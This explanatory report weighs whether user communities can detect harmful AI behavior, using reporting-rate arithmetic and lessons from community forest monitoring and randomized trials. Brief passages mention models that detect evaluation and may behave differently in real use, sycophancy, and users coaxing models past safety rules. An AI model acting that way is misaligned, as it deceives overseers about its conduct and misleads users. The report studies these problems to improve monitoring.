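# Can decentralized user communities reliably detect harmful AI model behavior?

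## What reliable detection by users would require

Before a company releases an AI model such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, it tests the model, sometimes with help from a government institute. But most of what a model does happens after release, when users see its behavior and no tester is present. OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users above 1.2 billion in December 2026, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. How far a society can rely on users to notice when something goes wrong is an open question, though parts of it can be measured.

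Harmful model behavior here means an output or action of an AI model that injures, misleads or endangers someone, or that breaks the developer's own stated rules. People who build reporting systems use two narrower terms. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as any condition or behavior that allows someone to violate a safety, security or similar policy, whether or not harm has followed, and an incident as a real event that has led to harm, loss or a policy violation. For example, a chatbot has a flaw if it will recommend a dangerous dose of a medicine when the question is worded a certain way, and an incident occurs if someone takes that dose.

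### Who watches now

Central oversight is testing and monitoring by the model's developer, a regulator or an official testing institute. A prominent example of such an institute is the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, set up in November 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in advanced models before release and counts similar bodies in ten other countries, but notes that the institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. This weakness became visible in September 2026, when *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. By 11 October, the White House had reportedly reversed a decision that blocked British officials from testing advanced American models, according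 to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026).

Detecting harmful behavior is difficult even for testers with full access to a model. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, lists several reasons. Tests mostly run in controlled settings that leave out the variety of real use, and the same input can produce different outputs. Some models can also detect that they are being evaluated, so they may behave differently in real use. Scale is another obstacle. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

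In decentralized detection, many people who do not answer to one body notice and report harmful model behavior. This can replace or supplement detection by a central body. Most of the people involved are ordinary users, few of whom have any training for the task. A much smaller group of volunteer testers does red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave in order to find its faults. Local deployers are organizations, such as hospitals, that use an AI system built by someone else. A hospital sees only part of a model's behavior, but it can check that behavior against patient records, which a person chatting at home usually lacks.

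### What "reliable" means

Reliable detection requires both sensitivity and precision. Sensitivity is the share of real problems that a monitoring system catches, and precision is the share of its reports that describe a real problem. Measuring either one requires ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of what happened. Rao and colleagues identify the shortage of ground truth as a barrier to monitoring deployed AI systems.

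The sensitivity of user reporting can be measured as the share of harmful occurrences that users report or as the share of underlying flaws that their reports reveal. If users report one occurrence in three hundred, sensitivity is very low by the first measure, but if the flaw appears ten thousand times a day, those reports may still reveal it the same day. The share of flaws revealed is usually the more important measure when deciding whether to fix a model, though the share of occurrences reported matters more to the person who received the bad answer.

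Reliable detection also requires speed, coverage and persistence. Speed is the time from the first occurrence of a harm to a response. Coverage is which harms get caught, and for whom. A system can do well on average and still miss every problem affecting people who write in a minority language, or every harm that develops slowly. Persistence is whether people are still watching in the third year, after the novelty has worn off and the grant money has run out. These properties conflict. If a company makes complaining easier, it will receive more reports of real problems but also more baseless ones, which will slow down the people who read them.

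### From an occurrence to a remedy

When a model produces a bad output, someone has to notice and report it, someone else has to check the report, and someone with the power to repair the model has to act. If any of these steps fails, the model stays as it was.

Users don't automatically notice harmful behavior. *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of why people give chatbots poor feedback, found that users under deadline pressure, or with little at stake, passed on what the model had written after minimal checking. Harmful exchanges can also be pleasant. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used software to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's model, for exchanges that could leave a user with distorted beliefs, borrowed moral judgments or actions at odds with the user's own values. Severe cases turned up in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.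 In a separate set of conversations that users had submitted with feedback, exchanges with moderate or severe potential for this kind of harm received thumbs-up ratings more often than average. These exchanges did not necessarily cause harm, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some people may simply want to defer. But anyone using low ratings to find such exchanges would have been misled.

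Detection also depends on the reporting rate, the share of people noticing a problem who go on to report it. The best available evidence comes from *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025), which covers nine weeks and about 36,000 turns of conversation between 372 Google software developers and a coding assistant. The developers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 turns, or 0.6%, spread over 2% of conversations. That is a share of all turns, including those with good answers, so it isn't a reporting rate, but the study's data also allow a rough upper limit. About 7% of turns, some 2,500, expressed negative sentiment about the assistant's previous answer. Even if every rating had been a complaint about one of those answers, developers would have complained about only 8% of them. A proper report takes more effort than a one-click rating because it requires filling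 in a form, and Longpre and colleagues found that even experienced AI researchers often did not know where to send one.

Whoever checks user reports has to separate real faults from matters of taste. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) collected complaints and corrections that people made spontaneously during chats, and had a model judge whether each would apply to any user who asked the same question. The model judged that 47.9% would. Many of the rest were like the complaint of a user who asked for a pasta recipe and then objected that it was not vegan. A human reviewer agreed with the model on 86.1% of a sample, so the share that applies to any user can reasonably be read as about half.

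Results from the same study suggest caution about automating this stage. A strong AI judge compared pairs of revised answers in which only one had fixed the fault the user pointed out. In cases drawn from real conversations, it picked the fixed answer only 34% to 54% of the time. These percentages are shaky, because the study's automatic test of whether a fault was fixed agreed only weakly with human annotators on real conversations. On artificial errors, where that agreement was strong, the judge picked the fixed answer 55% to 81% of the time, so a filter that relied on it would still discard many valid complaints.

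Whether user reports lead to action depends on who runs the reporting channel. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) sorts the possible operators by their distance from the model. A developer that collects reports can change the model quickly, but it can also ignore the reports or keep them private. A hospital can restrict how its staff use a product and press the vendor for changes. A charity or government agency may have only publicity and the law to rely on.

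### The arithmetic of rare behavior

The first links of the chain fit into a short formula. Let *N* be the number of conversations in some period, *p* the share of them in which the behavior occurs, *d* the chance that the person affected notices, and *r* the reporting rate. The expected number of true reports is

λ = *N* · *p* · *d* · *r*

If reports arrive independently of one another, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of rare and unconnected events, and the chance of receiving at least one is

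1 − e^(−λ)

People also report things that are not faults. Let *f* be the share of ordinary conversations that produce a mistaken report. Then

precision = *p*·*d*·*r* / (*p*·*d*·*r* + (1 − *p*)·*f*)

*N* cancels out because a larger public sends more true reports and more mistaken ones in the same proportion. Growth alone therefore doesn't increase the share of reports that are true.

The same logic applies to testing before release. If testers run *m* prompts and recognize the behavior whenever it appears, their chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*, which for small *p* is very nearly 1 − e^(−*mp*). Jones and colleagues use a more general version in which each prompt has its own probability of producing the behavior. The chance of seeing it at least once is then one minus the product of the probabilities that each prompt does not produce it.

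Suppose a developer tests a model on 100,000 prompts, then releases it into 100 million conversations a day. Users notice the behavior 30% of the time (*d* = 0.3) and report it 1% of the time when they notice it (*r* = 0.01). One ordinary conversation in 100,000 produces a mistaken report. These numbers are illustrative, and the rate of mistaken reports is probably optimistic, since 2% of the conversations at Google drew some kind of rating.

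| Behavior occurs in one conversation in | Chance that the test contains it | Occurrences a day | True reports a day | Mistaken reports a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 9.5% | 100 | 0.3 | 1,000 | 0.03% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 10,000 | 30 | 1,000 | 3% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 100,000 | 300 | 1,000 | 23% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 1,000,000 | 3,000 | 990 | 75% |

The test will probably miss the one-in-a-million behavior, which will then happen to a hundred people every day. The chance that at least one of them reports it is 26% on any given day and 88% over a week, so the developer will almost certainly receive a true report before long. But about 7,000 mistaken reports will also arrive each week, and nothing will distinguish the true one from them. For the one-in-a-hundred behavior, three in four reports are true, and there are too many for anyone to overlook.

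Aggregation is most useful in the middle rows. It means combining many individual reports to find a pattern that no single report proves. If thirty complaints among a thousand resemble one another and the rest do not, statistical tests can distinguish that cluster from chance, whereas someone reading each complaint alone would miss it.

In the table, every behavior common enough to produce a clear signal from users was also common enough to appear in the pre-release test. Because *N*·*d*·*r* is 300,000, user reports detect as much as one perfect reader would by reading 300,000 conversations a day. That is useful, especially as reports accumulate over many days, but it is equivalent to three pre-release tests a day, not a thousand. Central testers can also extrapolate from small samples. Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, and for misuse such as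 requests for dangerous chemistry, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time.

Test prompts often don't resemble real conversations, though both the table and the forecasts assume they do. If the behavior appears only in the fortieth message of a conversation about somebody's marriage, or only in Tagalog, then a test made of single English questions has a *p* of zero, whatever its size. Users can encounter such behavior because their circumstances vary, and that variety is a better reason to listen to them than their number is.

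Differences among users can also make detection harder. The formula treats the public as uniform, and a fairer version would calculate the product separately for each group and add the results. Suppose a fault affects one conversation in a thousand, but only among speakers of a language that accounts for 1% of use. With the same *d* and *r*, it yields three true reports a day, compared with 300 for a general fault. If an English reporting form makes those speakers half as likely to report, the number falls to 1.5. Dai and colleagues cite evidence from existing public reporting systems that different groups report different problems at different rates. The assumption of independence is also unrealistic. One widely shared post can teach thousands of people to recognize a behavior overnight, raising *d* and *r* together (and very likely *f*), so users are more likely to report faults that make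 entertaining posts.

Finally, if *d* is zero, the expected number of true reports is zero for any *N*, and the chance of at least one, 1 − e⁰, is also zero. More users would add ten thousand mistaken reports for every billion conversations they had, and no true ones. This is the real limit on detection by users, and it matters in practice. Rao and colleagues discuss the concern that some harm spreads across thousands of people and may be unobservable in any individual case. An applicant refused a loan by a biased algorithm sees one refusal, which looks like any other. Reports can still help if refused applicants say that they were refused and who they are, since someone else can then notice the pattern. Otherwise, someone in a different position has to detect the harm, such as a relative or a deployer with records.

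### Why forests are a useful comparison, and where they mislead

Hardly anyone has measured *d*, *r* or *f* for harmful AI behavior, but environmental science has spent decades on a similar problem. Community-based monitoring is regular observation of a forest, water source or other resource by the people who live near it or use it. It exists because, as with AI, the thing to watch is widely spread, experts are few and expensive, and users are already there. Its accuracy has also been measured, which is rarely true of AI reporting. *The Concept, Practice, Application, and Results of Locally Based Monitoring* (Danielsen, Enghoff and colleagues, 2021) reviews twenty years of such work, including five tests that compared local people's observations with those of scientists and found close agreement.

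Danielsen and colleagues also warn that without a baseline of truth, comparing villagers with scientists shows only whether the two agree, and both may be wrong. A community that earns money or harvesting rights from a healthy forest also has a reason to report that the forest is healthy, so organizers need spot checks by other people using other methods. AI users' motives can distort their feedback too. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found users praising models for going along with improper requests, often while trying to talk the model out of its safety rules.

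Danielsen and colleagues also distinguish between who collects observations, who interprets them and who makes decisions. Where local people did the collecting and interpreting, decisions typically came at least three to nine times faster than under monitoring by scientists, though they covered much smaller areas. When a chatbot user presses thumbs-down, the company that designed the button interprets the results and decides what to do. In the review's classification, this is outsiders' monitoring with local data collectors, and the speed advantage applies to arrangements in which villagers can pass a bylaw themselves. Hospitals are closer to the villagers' position because they can at least stop using a product.

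The comparison with villagers monitoring a forest is most misleading about what people can observe. Two villagers can walk the same path and count the same trees, but conversations with a model are private, and a second person who types the same words may get a different answer. Villagers also tend to know their forest well because they have lived off it, whereas people often ask a model a question because they do not know the answer, which makes them poor judges of its response. Finally, much of what the environmental tests measured was abundance, such as whether the amount of wood or the number of birds was rising or falling, and skill at estimating common quantities is weak evidence of skill at catching a one-in-a-million event.

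Models can also change much faster than forests. A careful forest survey stays roughly accurate for a season, but a developer can replace a model overnight, and last month's reports then no longer describe the current model. Unlike a forest, a model can also be sycophantic, meaning that it tends to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. Sycophancy is a known result of training models partly on human approval, and it is a fault that itself lowers *d*.

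## Villagers and scientists surveying the same forests

Researchers usually test how accurately local people monitor a forest by having villagers and trained scientists survey the same place and comparing the results. Danielsen and colleagues conclude from their five tests, in tropical and temperate forests and in the Arctic, that local people can supply accurate data without help from outside experts. Other researchers, who reviewed a much larger set of comparisons, were more pessimistic. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the observers had to look for and how much error one accepts.

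### Measuring trees

Two of the five tests concerned biomass, the dry weight of the trees on a hectare of land. Foresters use it to calculate how much carbon a forest stores, which matters for REDD+, a United Nations policy that lets developing countries earn money by reducing emissions from forest loss. Satellites easily detect clearings but have trouble detecting the loss of a few trees at a time, and professional ground surveys are expensive.

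*At the heart of REDD+* (Danielsen, Skutsch and colleagues, 2011) compared villagers with professional foresters in India and Tanzania. The villagers, who had only primary schooling, trained for ten days. They then counted the trees in sample plots, measured heights and trunk diameters, and entered the numbers into a handheld computer that calculated the biomass. The foresters worked independently, in the same plots in India and in new, larger ones in Tanzania. *Community Monitoring for REDD+* (Danielsen, Adrian and colleagues, 2013) then tested a simpler method in nine forests in Indonesia, China, Laos and Vietnam. Villagers there trained for one or two days, and one staff member from a research or non-profit organization supervised their work.

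*Validating Community-Led Forest Biomass Assessments* (Venter et al., 2015) describes the most thorough check, done in Papua New Guinea. Three village teams trained for three days, then laid out and measured 41 plots in roadless mountain forest without assistance. Experts remeasured all of them.

| Forest | Plots | Villagers' estimate (tonnes per hectare) | Experts' estimate | Difference | Statistically significant? |
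|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, dense oak | 14 | 426 | 453 | −6% | No |
| India, oak | 15 | 280 | 283 | −1% | No |
| India, degraded | 7 | 38 | 42 | −9% | No |
| Tanzania | 89 | 42 | 43 | −2% | No |
| Indonesia | 64 | 381 | 449 | −15% | Yes |
| China, site 1 | 30 | 332 | 303 | +10% | Yes |
| China, site 2 | 30 | 235 | 219 | +7% | No |
| Laos, site 1 | 32 | 293 | 301 | −3% | No |
| Laos, site 2 | 30 | 204 | 208 | −2% | Yes |
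| Vietnam, four sites | 103 | 51 to 106 | 52 to 105 | −3% to +2% | No |
| Papua New Guinea | 41 | about 550 | about 605 | −9% | No |

In 13 of these 14 forests, the villagers' average came within 10% of the experts', a good result for people with a few days of training. In Indonesia, the exception, villagers' figures also varied most from plot toplot, so they would have needed about 30 plots to match the precision foresters reached with 15. Before comparing the averages, Danielsen, Adrian and colleagues also excluded two plots where villagers had recorded trunk circumferences two to five meters larger than the foresters had, errors that are easy to spot but only if someone checks for them.

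The study in Papua New Guinea best shows where errors come from. Tree heights accounted for 42% of the total discrepancy and missed trees for another 37%. In a sample of about 1,400 trees, the villagers missed 37 and recorded 32 that did not belong, so their counts were almost right. But the trees they missed were thicker on average than the extra ones, and a thick tree weighs far more than a thin one. Among trees that both groups measured, the largest 14% produced 85% of the discrepancy. Observers can therefore get nearly every item right and still misjudge the total if their few mistakes involve the items that contribute most to it.

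### Patrols and memory

People doing a biomass survey know which trees to measure, but watching for harm is more like a patrol, in which the observer doesn't know beforehand whether there is anything to find. Danielsen, Skutsch and colleagues also compared villagers' and scientists' counts of cut trees, a sign of forest degradation, at 15 sites in Tanzania and Madagascar. Across all sites the rates were almost identical, at 0.50 cut trees an hour for villagers and 0.48 for scientists.

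The individual sites look much worse than the average, in which errors in opposite directions canceled out. At Kidabaga and Lulanzi, two Tanzanian forests where cutting was rare, scientists found 14 cut trees in 114 hours of walking. Villagers found none in 149 hours, though at the scientists' rates they should have found about 16. At Nyang'oro, also in Tanzania, villagers reported more than twice the scientists' rate. The villagers kept to existing trails while the scientists walked away from them, which may explain the gaps, but loggers who want to avoid notice also have reason to stay off the trails. Of all these comparisons, the one at Kidabaga and Lulanzi, where villagers detected none of the cutting, is most like catching a rare fault in an AI model.

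A longer test, in Madagascar, Nicaragua, the Philippines and Tanzania, had better results. For two and a half years, villagers on foot patrols and scientists on fixed routes recorded 68 forest resources and uses, including birds, mammals, snares and fires. Their records formed 300 pairs, each following one resource at one site from quarter to quarter. Danielsen and colleagues found that the two groups' records showed very similar trends. Trends are easier to detect than single events, however, because a villager who overlooks half the snares every quarter will still notice when their number doubles.

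The last two tests relied on memory. At nine sites in Nicaragua's Bosawás reserve, groups of villagers discussed how common various plants, birds and mammals were, and their answers compared well with counts that other villagers and scientists made while walking set routes. In Disko Bay, Greenland, community members described changes in the abundance of 24 natural resources, and the researchers checked these descriptions against the scientific literature. Twelve matched it, and two, on nearshore Greenland halibut and breeding Arctic terns, conflicted with it. The researchers found no scientific data for the other ten.

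Twelve matches out of 14 is 86%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 57% to 98%. The ten unchecked answers are a good reason to ask local people, who may have been the only ones watching, but they are not evidence of accuracy.

Local observers have caught some rare and serious events. Danielsen and colleagues cite hunters in Central Africa whose monitoring between 2001 and 2003 revealed Ebola outbreaks among wild animals before each of five human outbreaks. Health authorities twice received a warning weeks before people fell ill.

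### Why "not significantly different" is weak evidence

In *The Accuracy of Citizen Science Data*, Aceves-Bueno, Adeleye and colleagues (2017) reviewed 63 studies, all published before 2014, containing 1,363 comparisons of volunteers' environmental data with reference data, usually from professionals. Volunteers' data did not differ significantly from the reference data in 62% of the comparisons that used a significance test. The correlation was at least 0.5 in 51% of the comparisons that reported one, and agreement was at least 80% in 55% of those that measured it. Aceves-Bueno and colleagues consider these standards fairly low. Even so, 73% of the studies' abstracts described the volunteers' data favorably, with words such as "reliable" or "comparable", partly because researchers had no shared definition of those words.

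The 62% is the most favorable of these figures and probably the least informative. A significance test divides the difference between two averages by its standard error, which measures how much that difference would vary by chance from one sample to the next. Small samples have large standard errors, so even a serious discrepancy may not count as significant.

The degraded forest in India is an example. The standard errors were 4.7 tonnes for the villagers' average and 4.6 for the foresters', so the standard error of the difference was about

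√(4.7² + 4.6²) ≈ 6.6 tonnes

With seven plots per group, a difference becomes significant only at about 2.2 standard errors, or 14 tonnes. The villagers' estimate could have been off by a third of the foresters' 42 tonnes and still have counted as "not significantly different". Danielsen, Skutsch and colleagues acknowledged the problem and calculated that an 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference in biomass required at least 35 plots, which only the Tanzanian site had. For cut trees, they needed 300 quarterly records and had 99 across all sites.

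A difference can also be statistically significant but too small to matter to forest managers. In one Laotian forest, a 2% difference was significant because the researchers compared the results plot by plot, which removes much of the random variation.

Villagers in Papua New Guinea almost certainly underestimated biomass, which the test also failed to detect. Venter and colleagues reported no significant difference between the villagers' and experts' estimates (*p* = 0.23), yet the villagers' estimate was lower in 32 of 41 plots (78%). If villagers were equally likely to err in either direction, a split that lopsided would occur about once in 2,300 tries. The reported standard error suggests a shortfall of between 1% and 17%, which is small enough for someone who can tolerate an error of 20% but not for someone who needs to stay within 10%. Aceves-Bueno and colleagues accordingly recommend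 that researchers decide how much error is acceptable before collecting data.

The other two measures also have weaknesses. Correlation does not detect consistent bias. If villagers recorded half the experts' weight for every tree, the two sets of figures would correlate perfectly. Percentage agreement includes agreement by chance, which is especially misleading for rare events. If one plot in a hundred contains a snare, a person who writes "none" for every plot without looking will agree with a perfect observer 99% of the time. AI users who never reported anything would also score high on this measure if harmful behavior were rare.

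### What makes observers more accurate

Aceves-Bueno and colleagues also examined which project features were associated with higher percentage agreement. Agreement was about 22 percentage points higher with training and about 19 points higher when volunteers took part for seven months to a year, though the result for duration fell just short of conventional significance (*p* = 0.057). Volunteers with an economic or health stake in the subject scored 68 points higher than others, which may help explain why villagers who live off a forest do so well in Danielsen's tests.

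These numbers are more reliable for the direction of each effect than for its size. The statistical model accounted for only a fifth of the variation, and it can predict an impossible agreement of more than 150% for trained people with a stake in a marine project. It also estimated, oddly, that people who monitored repeatedly scored 13 points lower than those who monitored once. It gave no estimate for task difficulty.

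A more recent comparison, *Assessing the limits* (Dimitriadis, Konsta and colleagues, 2026), fills that gap. It analyzed fieldwork from 2012 to 2016 in which recreational divers monitored the Mediterranean seabed. In one exercise, 27 volunteers in France, Greece and Türkiye studied an online guide, attended a short briefing, and then inspected the same marked squares of seabed as expert scientists. They identified threats correctly 80% of the time on average and did well on litter, anchor damage and abandoned fishing gear. But they were right only 63% of the time about sediment settling on the seabed, and 48% of the time about dying tissue on marine animals, which can be a sign of a marine heatwave. Each answer was either "present" or "absent", so 48% is no better than random guessing.

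In the other exercise, 91 divers in Greece had to say whether three kinds of fish were present. Gilthead sea bream were absent, but 58% of divers reported them, probably because they resemble related species. Pufferfish are hard to mistake for anything else, but 30% of divers falsely reported them too. An invasive rabbitfish was abundant at the site, and 51% failed to report it. Asking about a fish by name may have encouraged some of the false reports, but it cannot explain why half the divers missed the rabbitfish.

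Familiarity with the site made a large difference. Among divers who had made ten or fewer dives there, 5% were right about the sea bream, compared with 92% of those who had made more than twenty. The experienced group had only 13 members, so its exact figure is uncertain, but the gap is far too large to be chance. Familiarity may also help with AI models. Someone who has used a model daily for months knows how it normally answers and has a better chance than a newcomer of noticing a change. It would help less with harms that are more like dying tissue than litter, such as an answer that is fluent, pleasant and subtly wrong.

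### Who runs the tests, and who gains from the results

The people who assessed these schemes often helped run them. Danielsen and colleagues spent twenty years helping communities and governments set up local monitoring, and in two of their five tests the local scheme existed only for the test. Venter and colleagues trained the villagers whose work they later judged. Community representatives also picked participants for their interest and experience, so the monitors were probably more skilled than the average villager, as Danielsen, Adrian and colleagues concede. This doesn't make the measurements wrong, but they describe people who were selected, trained and often supervised, unlike most AI users.

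The scientists' data can be wrong as well. Danielsen and colleagues cite an Australian study in which Indigenous observers found shyer lizards that scientists surveying the same population tended to miss. The scientists in the four-country patrol test walked line transects, fixed routes along which an observer counts what is visible. *Line Transect Surveys Underdetect Terrestrial Mammals* (Fragoso, Levi and colleagues, 2016) disputes the accuracy of that method. If villagers' counts matched transect counts of mammals, both groups may have overlooked the same animals. In Papua New Guinea, the experts never measured the plots a second time, so nobody knows how much their own measurements would have varied.

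A harder problem is that villagers may be tempted to report a healthy forest when money or harvesting rights depend on it. *At the heart of REDD+* also notes that a government might pressure villagers to exaggerate, since the government would also receive credit for the carbon. The accuracy tests reveal little about this danger. In Papua New Guinea, for instance, the villagers earned a standard wage whatever they found.

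*Towards a more balanced view of the potentials of locally-based monitoring* argues that shared management of resources by states and communities is full of power struggles, and that people will use monitoring data in them when they expect rights or benefits to follow. Danielsen and colleagues found an example in their own Tanzanian project. The monitors were mostly better-educated crop farmers from the wealthier part of each village, and some used the results to argue against giving pastoralists a say in managing the forest.

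The spot checks that Danielsen and colleagues recommend are a form of triangulation, which means checking a result with different observers, methods or sources of data. Organizers can also compare villagers' reports with satellite images or search the data for implausible trends. Random spot checks are good at catching made-up data. If a village has made up results for ten plots and inspectors recheck a tenth of all plots, they have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of rechecking at least one of the ten.

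They work much less well against slight exaggeration. Detecting a 20% difference in biomass took at least 35 plots. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 140, because halving the difference quadruples the number of plots needed. Inspectors would then be doing nearly the whole survey themselves, which would remove most of the savings from using villagers.

### How quickly communities act, and how long they continue

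Local monitoring has a clearer advantage in prompting action. Danielsen and colleagues' figure of three to nine times faster decisions comes from a comparison of 104 published monitoring systems. In one example from the Philippines, a community group reported that fish were declining in a bay, and the municipality banned nets and compressors there. Seven months later, fish had reportedly become more abundant.

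Within ten months of starting to monitor their forests, 23 communities in Tanzania proposed 181 changes in how people used them. Scientists had independently identified the most serious threats to each forest, and 21 of the communities proposed measures against those threats. Village committees had carried out three-quarters of these measures when the researchers checked. In eight protected areas in the Philippines, Danielsen and colleagues compared methods such as group discussions and field diaries, which involved 350 local people, with photography and transects by park staff alone. The local methods led to far more interventions for about the same recurring government expense.

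An intervention is only a decision, though, so counting interventions does not measure whether the forest benefited. Randomized trials are better suited to that. The difference in speed is also partly due to scale, because a village can pass a bylaw faster than a country can pass a law, whoever collected the data. Of the 45 scientist-run systems in the comparison, 44% informed decisions about whole regions, 38% about nations and 18% about international conventions. This is a serious limitation for AI, because repairing a model is a central decision that affects every user at once.

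There is less evidence on whether community monitoring lasts. Shortly after the Tanzanian scheme began, its organizers left it to the villagers. Researchers returned four years later and found it still running in most of the 23 villages without outside help. Of the 160 households they surveyed in four villages, 86% said that the monitoring benefited them, and all of those named protection against encroachment on the forest as the main benefit. In one village, monitors had used their records in negotiations with neighboring villages as proof that they knew the forest best. The villagers' interest in protecting their forest casts doubt on the data, but it may also have kept them collecting it. People who report a chatbot's mistakes rarely gain anything comparable.

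Danielsen and colleagues note that many other monitoring programs stopped when their funding did, though they don't say how many, so the Tanzanian scheme may be an unusual success. Programs that fail early are also expensive. In Southeast Asia, Danielsen, Adrian and colleagues found that villagers' surveys cost more per plot than professional ones in the first year in all five study areas, because of the training. Averaged over four years, the estimated costs were about equal or somewhat lower for villagers, but only if the trained people were still doing the surveys.

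## Trials of community monitoring in six countries

Villagers in Tanzania kept monitoring their forests and changed the rules for using them, but without a comparison to similar villages that did not monitor, we cannot know whether this helped the forests. Six research teams made such comparisons elsewhere by randomly choosing which communities would start monitoring.

### Ostrom's claim about monitoring

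Forests, fisheries and groundwater are common-pool resources, meaning that it is hard to keep people from using them and that whatever one person takes is unavailable to others. Each user gains by taking more while everyone shares the damage, a problem the ecologist Garrett Hardin called the tragedy of the commons in 1968. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom won the Nobel Prize in economics for showing that communities can avoid it without selling the resource or handing it to the state. Her case studies pointed to conditions that successful communities shared. *Can community monitoring save the commons?* (Eisenbarth, Graham and Rigterink, 2021) lists four of them: users help make the rules, community members monitor the resource, penalties start small and rise, and settling a dispute costs little. Monitoring arguably comes first, because a village cannot easily punish or discuss overuse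 that nobody has noticed.

Ostrom's condition also concerns who does the monitoring. Before their own trial in Uganda, Eisenbarth and colleagues found that someone monitored the forest at least once a week in three out of four villages. But most of these monitors came from outside, and only 8% of villages reported that inhabitants volunteered. Of the villagers surveyed, 46% said they found it difficult to judge even the size of the forest. Little of what this central monitoring revealed reached the people who used the forest.

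*Composing games into complex institutions* describes small irrigation systems in Nepal, compared by Ostrom and others, where farmers appointed their own monitors and paid them in different ways. Some paid a fixed fee, some paid a share of the crop, and some let the monitor keep the fines. The choice matters because a monitor on a fixed fee can collect it without doing much, while one who keeps the fines profits from accusing people.

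Case studies like Ostrom's cannot prove that monitoring causes success, because the communities chose to monitor. Suppose villages with respected leaders are more likely to organize patrols and also more likely to settle quarrels over firewood. Their forests would be healthier than other villages' even if the patrols achieved nothing. Randomly assigning which villages monitor removes this problem, since villages with respected leaders are then about equally likely to end up in either group.

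### How the trials worked

The trials belonged to a program of Evidence in Governance and Politics (EGAP), a research network. According to EGAP's *Natural Resource Governance*, it began in 2016, and the British government's aid department gave each team between $150,000 and $250,000. Slough, Rubenson and colleagues, in *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts*, pooled the results. The 747 communities included 400 that the researchers had randomly assigned to monitoring and 347 that they had not. A policy brief of the same name by Purohit gives the design of each trial:

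| Country | Resource | Main threat | Communities with monitoring | Without | Months | Main measure of use or damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Groundwater | Drought, overuse | 80 | 40 | 12 | Electricity used by wells |
| China | Surface water | Pollution by individuals and industry | 80 | 80 | 15 | Pollutants in the water |
| Costa Rica | Groundwater | Drought, overuse | 81 | 80 | 12 | Electricity used by wells, water quality |
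| Liberia | Forest | Overcutting by residents | 60 | 60 | 12 | Deforestation |
| Peru | Forest | Extraction by outsiders | 39 | 37 | 13 | Deforestation |
| Uganda | Forest | Overcutting by residents | 60 | 50 | 12 | Deforestation, forest quality |

Organizers introduced the program at village workshops in every country except China, where the communities were urban neighborhoods. They trained the monitors and paid them to report monthly or quarterly for at least a year. The monitors' findings then went to residents through leaflets, posters or meetings, and in most countries also to a body that managed the resource.

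In Uganda, village leaders helped recruit six monitors per village who could read and count, had time to spare and owned a mobile phone. Every month, the monitors walked existing paths into the forest and recorded cut trees and branches, grazing animals and charcoal production. They then presented the results at a village meeting, using a poster designed for people who could not read well, and led a discussion.

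The teams asked the same question in every country and committed to their methods beforehand. In Newswise's *Community Involvement in Natural Resource Management Leads to Less Overexploitation*, Paul Ferraro, who co-edited the journal issue containing the trials, says they did this because scientists earn professional rewards for impressive results and for being first, which makes findings less accurate and discourages them from repeating studies in new places.

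The communities were not typical, even though they were assigned at random. In Costa Rica, the researchers drew them from 161 that had expressed interest. In Peru, leaders of Indigenous federations picked 76 of 122 eligible communities after considering how interested each seemed, how practical the work would be and whether it was safe. The results therefore come from places where monitoring had a reasonable chance of starting.

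### Who kept monitoring, and why Brazil did not

In five of the six countries, at least 80% of the communities assigned to monitoring carried it out in every quarter of the year, so outsiders can evidently start a monitoring scheme and keep it going for a year. But a community could monitor in every quarter and still miss some months. Ugandan monitors sent in results an average of nine times in twelve months, even though they were paid.

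Brazil was the exception. The program there worked in Ceará, a state in the dry northeast where rural communities increasingly depend on groundwater but did not monitor it. It supplied water-level sensors, and monitors were supposed to report by text message. Few communities took up monitoring, and it declined over the year. Purohit suggests this was because the partner organizations had a weaker local presence than elsewhere and the instruments were unusable in some communities.

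*Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* (2021) describes the implementation as careful and examines features of the communities that might explain the low uptake. Monitoring was less likely where leaders or residents had difficulty coordinating, where physical barriers made the water hard to measure, where people had other sources of water, and where the supply varied little. The researchers looked for these patterns after they knew uptake was low, so they are better treated as hypotheses than as tested causes.

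These hypotheses are still plausible, and the last two also apply to AI. People with a second source of water have less reason to measure the first, and people with three chatbots on their phones can switch to another one instead of reporting a bad answer. Monitors also have little to report when a water level hardly changes or a model almost always behaves well, although the model's rare failures may be the ones that matter most.

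### Satellite alerts and paid patrols in Peru

The Peruvian trial is the most relevant to AI because it combined central and local detection. Peru's government runs Geobosques, a platform that uses satellite images to find where trees have disappeared. Slough, Kopas and Urpelainen (2021), in *Satellite-based deforestation alerts with training and incentives for patrolling facilitate community monitoring*, note a lack of evidence that satellite alerts reduce deforestation, globally or in Latin America. One possible explanation is that the alerts seldom reach the people who live nearby. Those people often learn of a clearing only when it is well under way. The average community in the trial had 486 people and about 6,500 hectares of land, too much for anyone to search regularly on foot.

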